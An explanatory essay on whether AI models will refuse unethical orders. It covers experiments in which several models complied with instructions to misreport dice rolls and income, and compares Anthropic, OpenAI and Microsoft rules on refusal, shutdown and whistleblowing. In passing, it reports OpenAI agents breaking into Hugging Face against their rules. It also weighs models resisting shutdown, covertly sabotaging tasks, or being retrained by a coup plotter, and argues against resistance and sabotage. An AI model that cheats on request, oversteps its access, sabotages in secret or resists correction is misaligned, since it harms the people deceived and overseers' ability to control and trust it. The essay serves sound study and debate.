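Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and earned more if they followed the instructions. By the instruction writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. The researchers found no evidence that people asked AI agents to cheat more than they asked humans.

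When the instructions called for cheating on every roll, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Many human agents reported honestly instead, though it cost them money.

A further study tested tax evasion. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross as a tax. This time they did ask machines to cheat slightly more than human agents. They wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%. Across the dice and tax tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, while AI agents carried out about 95% in the dice task and 60% in the tax task.

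The researchers also tried adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity helped less than a sentence forbidding the model to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. The ban worked best when it came at the end of the user's instructions. An honest company could use such bans against a dishonest employee if it foresaw how he would cheat. Bans offer no protection from an owner who wants the cheating, because he won't add them.

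These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not match the compliance rates of models in December 2026. Newer models aren't necessarily more willing to refuse, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the warnings. The dial results depend less on the model, because participants chose their settings before the machine did anything.

The stakes were also tiny, and a model that lies about dice for a few cents might still refuse to help overthrow a government. But large wrongs require a lot of routine work. A mass arrest needs address lists, transport schedules and payroll changes, and a model that is given only one of these tasks may have no reason to object. A human clerk might have the same difficulty, but she can read the news and talk to her coworkers.

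### What three companies want their models to do

A developer can train a model to refuse some orders. Anthropic set out its rules in January 2026 in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document it uses in training. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and revises it often. The table uses the version from late 2025. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct on 14 September 2026. The 37-page draft is meant to guide models from 2027 onwards, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026).

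| Company | Harmful orders | Correction and shutdown | Reporting wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refuse serious wrongs, even if Anthropic asks | May object, but must not undermine human oversight | Not to outsiders without authorisation, for now |
| OpenAI | Refuse certain severe harms, whoever asks | Must not try to preserve itself or evade shutdown | Must not act as an enforcer of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing |
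| Microsoft (draft) | Not among the four main constraints | Must never resist | Not among the four main constraints |

Anthropic addresses the loss of human refusal most directly. Askell and colleagues write that seizing power illegitimately has usually required many people's cooperation, and they want Claude's refusal to be a check on power, as those people's refusal could be. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, quotes their comparison of Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. Askell and colleagues say Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

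Claude should also be open about refusing. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Claude may keep its reasons to itself but should make clear that it isn't helping. This rules out pretending to cooperate while deliberately doing bad work. A human official who loses the arrest list on purpose might be a hero, but if models secretly sabotaged tasks they disapproved of, nobody could rely on them.

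Microsoft's draft puts more weight on obedience. Rosenbacke and colleagues list its four constraints: a model must never resist correction or shutdown, expand its scope without authorisation, adopt goals nobody gave it, or hide its reasoning from human auditors. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that Microsoft asserts its AI isn't conscious and rejects the idea that models could have rights, while Anthropic is deeply uncertain about Claude's moral status. Both companies nevertheless agree that a model shouldn't fight its shutdown.

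These statements describe what the companies want. Anthropic concedes that training is imperfect and that Claude may not behave as the document describes. It says it will report the differences it finds. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though the company's published rules already prohibited its models from pursuing goals of their own.

### Why a model may decline but not resist

A model needs less justification to decline a task than to resist shutdown, because a model that resists shutdown is also deciding for other people. Similarly, an employee needs less justification to refuse work than to stop a project.

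The rule also makes sense because the model may be mistaken. If it wrongly refuses to draft a letter, someone else can write it, and engineers can correct the model. If it wrongly resists being switched off, it also prevents engineers from correcting the mistake. Askell and colleagues rank human oversight above the model's other ethical principles at present for this reason. Training might have given Claude bad values without anyone, including Claude, noticing, so they want it to accept oversight even when it is confident that it is right.

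They deny that this is "blind obedience". Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part, but it may not deceive or otherwise undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who tell it to stop.

The difference between refusal and active resistance is less clear when many people depend on one model. If a model ran a country's hospitals and every copy stopped work at once, its refusal could do as much harm as active resistance. A refusal leaves other people free to act only if they have another way to do the job. This is a reason to keep trained staff and a second supplier, even when one model could do all the work more cheaply.

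### A president who controls the off switch

Suppose a president has lost an election and wants to stay in power. He tells the interior ministry to have its AI system list the judges likely to rule against him, find their home addresses and draft warrants for their arrest. The model refuses. The minister orders the ministry's engineers to shut it down and replace it with a version that will comply.

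Under Anthropic's rules, the model should refuse the first order. Its response to the second is less obvious, because a president who is overturning an election may not be an appropriate person to oversee the model. Askell and colleagues anticipate such cases. If the normal chain of oversight has broken down, they want Claude to stop helping and become passive, but not to lie, sabotage equipment, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown. The engineers can therefore switch it off, and the arrests may go ahead.

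That is hard to accept, because most people would admire a clerk who burned the list. But the model has only the information people give it, and a plotter could feed it false reports that the *elected* government was staging a coup. A model trained to resist illegitimate rulers would then resist the legitimate one. Anyone who could deceive the model would have the help of a system that nobody could switch off. Until people can check a model's judgement much better than they can now, the rule against resisting seems right even in this case.

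Forbidding an AI to resist correction makes its refusal a weaker check than a human's. A minister can dismiss a police officer who refuses an order, but he can't retrain her to obey, whereas an AI can be retrained. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the ban on resisting "the right rule for the machine" but add that it leaves open who controls the machine. If the president controls it, he will want a model that never resists correction, because he can retrain it when it refuses his orders.

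The protection then has to come from people again. If Anthropic runs the model on its own servers, the minister needs the company's help to retrain it, and the company's staff can refuse. If the ministry has a model with public weights, a few of its own engineers may be able to retrain it. A legislature could make such retraining harder by requiring a second body, such as a court, to approve any change to how a government model responds to unlawful orders. It could also require the ministry to send a record of every refusal to an inspector the minister can't dismiss.

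Such records would partly make up for the rules against whistleblowing. Those rules make sense because models talk to so many people. If a model handled 100 million conversations a day and wrongly reported one in 100,000, it would make 1,000 false accusations daily. An approved reporting channel avoids some of this danger because a person would read the report before anyone acted on it. Anthropic's rules allow Claude to use such a channel if someone with the proper authority has set it up.

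### Who writes the refusals

A company also gains power by deciding what its model refuses. If most offices in a country used the same model, its developer could make some lawful projects slow or expensive by training the model to decline them, and voters could not remove the people who made that choice. The Pentagon raised a similar complaint about Anthropic's limits on military use.

The choice of values is also open to dispute. A University of Oxford commentary points out that Anthropic's constitution never uses the term "human rights", although the 2023 version referred to the UN's Universal Declaration. According to the commentary, the current document covers privacy and equal treatment but doesn't clearly include other rights, such as freedom of religion. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* says that the constitution is in practice a tool for training a model, and doesn't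 bind Anthropic or make it legally liable.

Defenders can reply that published rules are at least open to challenge. Anthropic lets anyone copy and reuse its constitution. Microsoft invited public comments on its draft for six weeks, including on questions it hadn't settled, such as how a model should treat someone in a sensitive state. Every model is trained to behave in some way, so a company that published no rules would have just as much influence and be harder to criticise. Publication also lets testers compare what a model does with what its developer said it would do.

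This is a good argument for publishing the rules, but it doesn't show that the company should have the final say on them. Microsoft can ignore every comment it receives. A legislature could list a few things that any model used by the state must refuse to do, such as help cancel an election, and leave the companies to decide the rest. A company would find it hard to use that list to promote its own politics, because the list would cover only what nearly everyone already agrees is wrong.

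The published rules also leave out some of the models that matter most for a coup. Askell and colleagues wrote the constitution for Anthropic's general-access models, and say that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A government or a company's leaders would be more likely to attempt a coup with a specialised or internal model than with the chatbot the public uses. Anthropic could publish the rules for those models too, or at least say which refusals it has removed and who approved the change.
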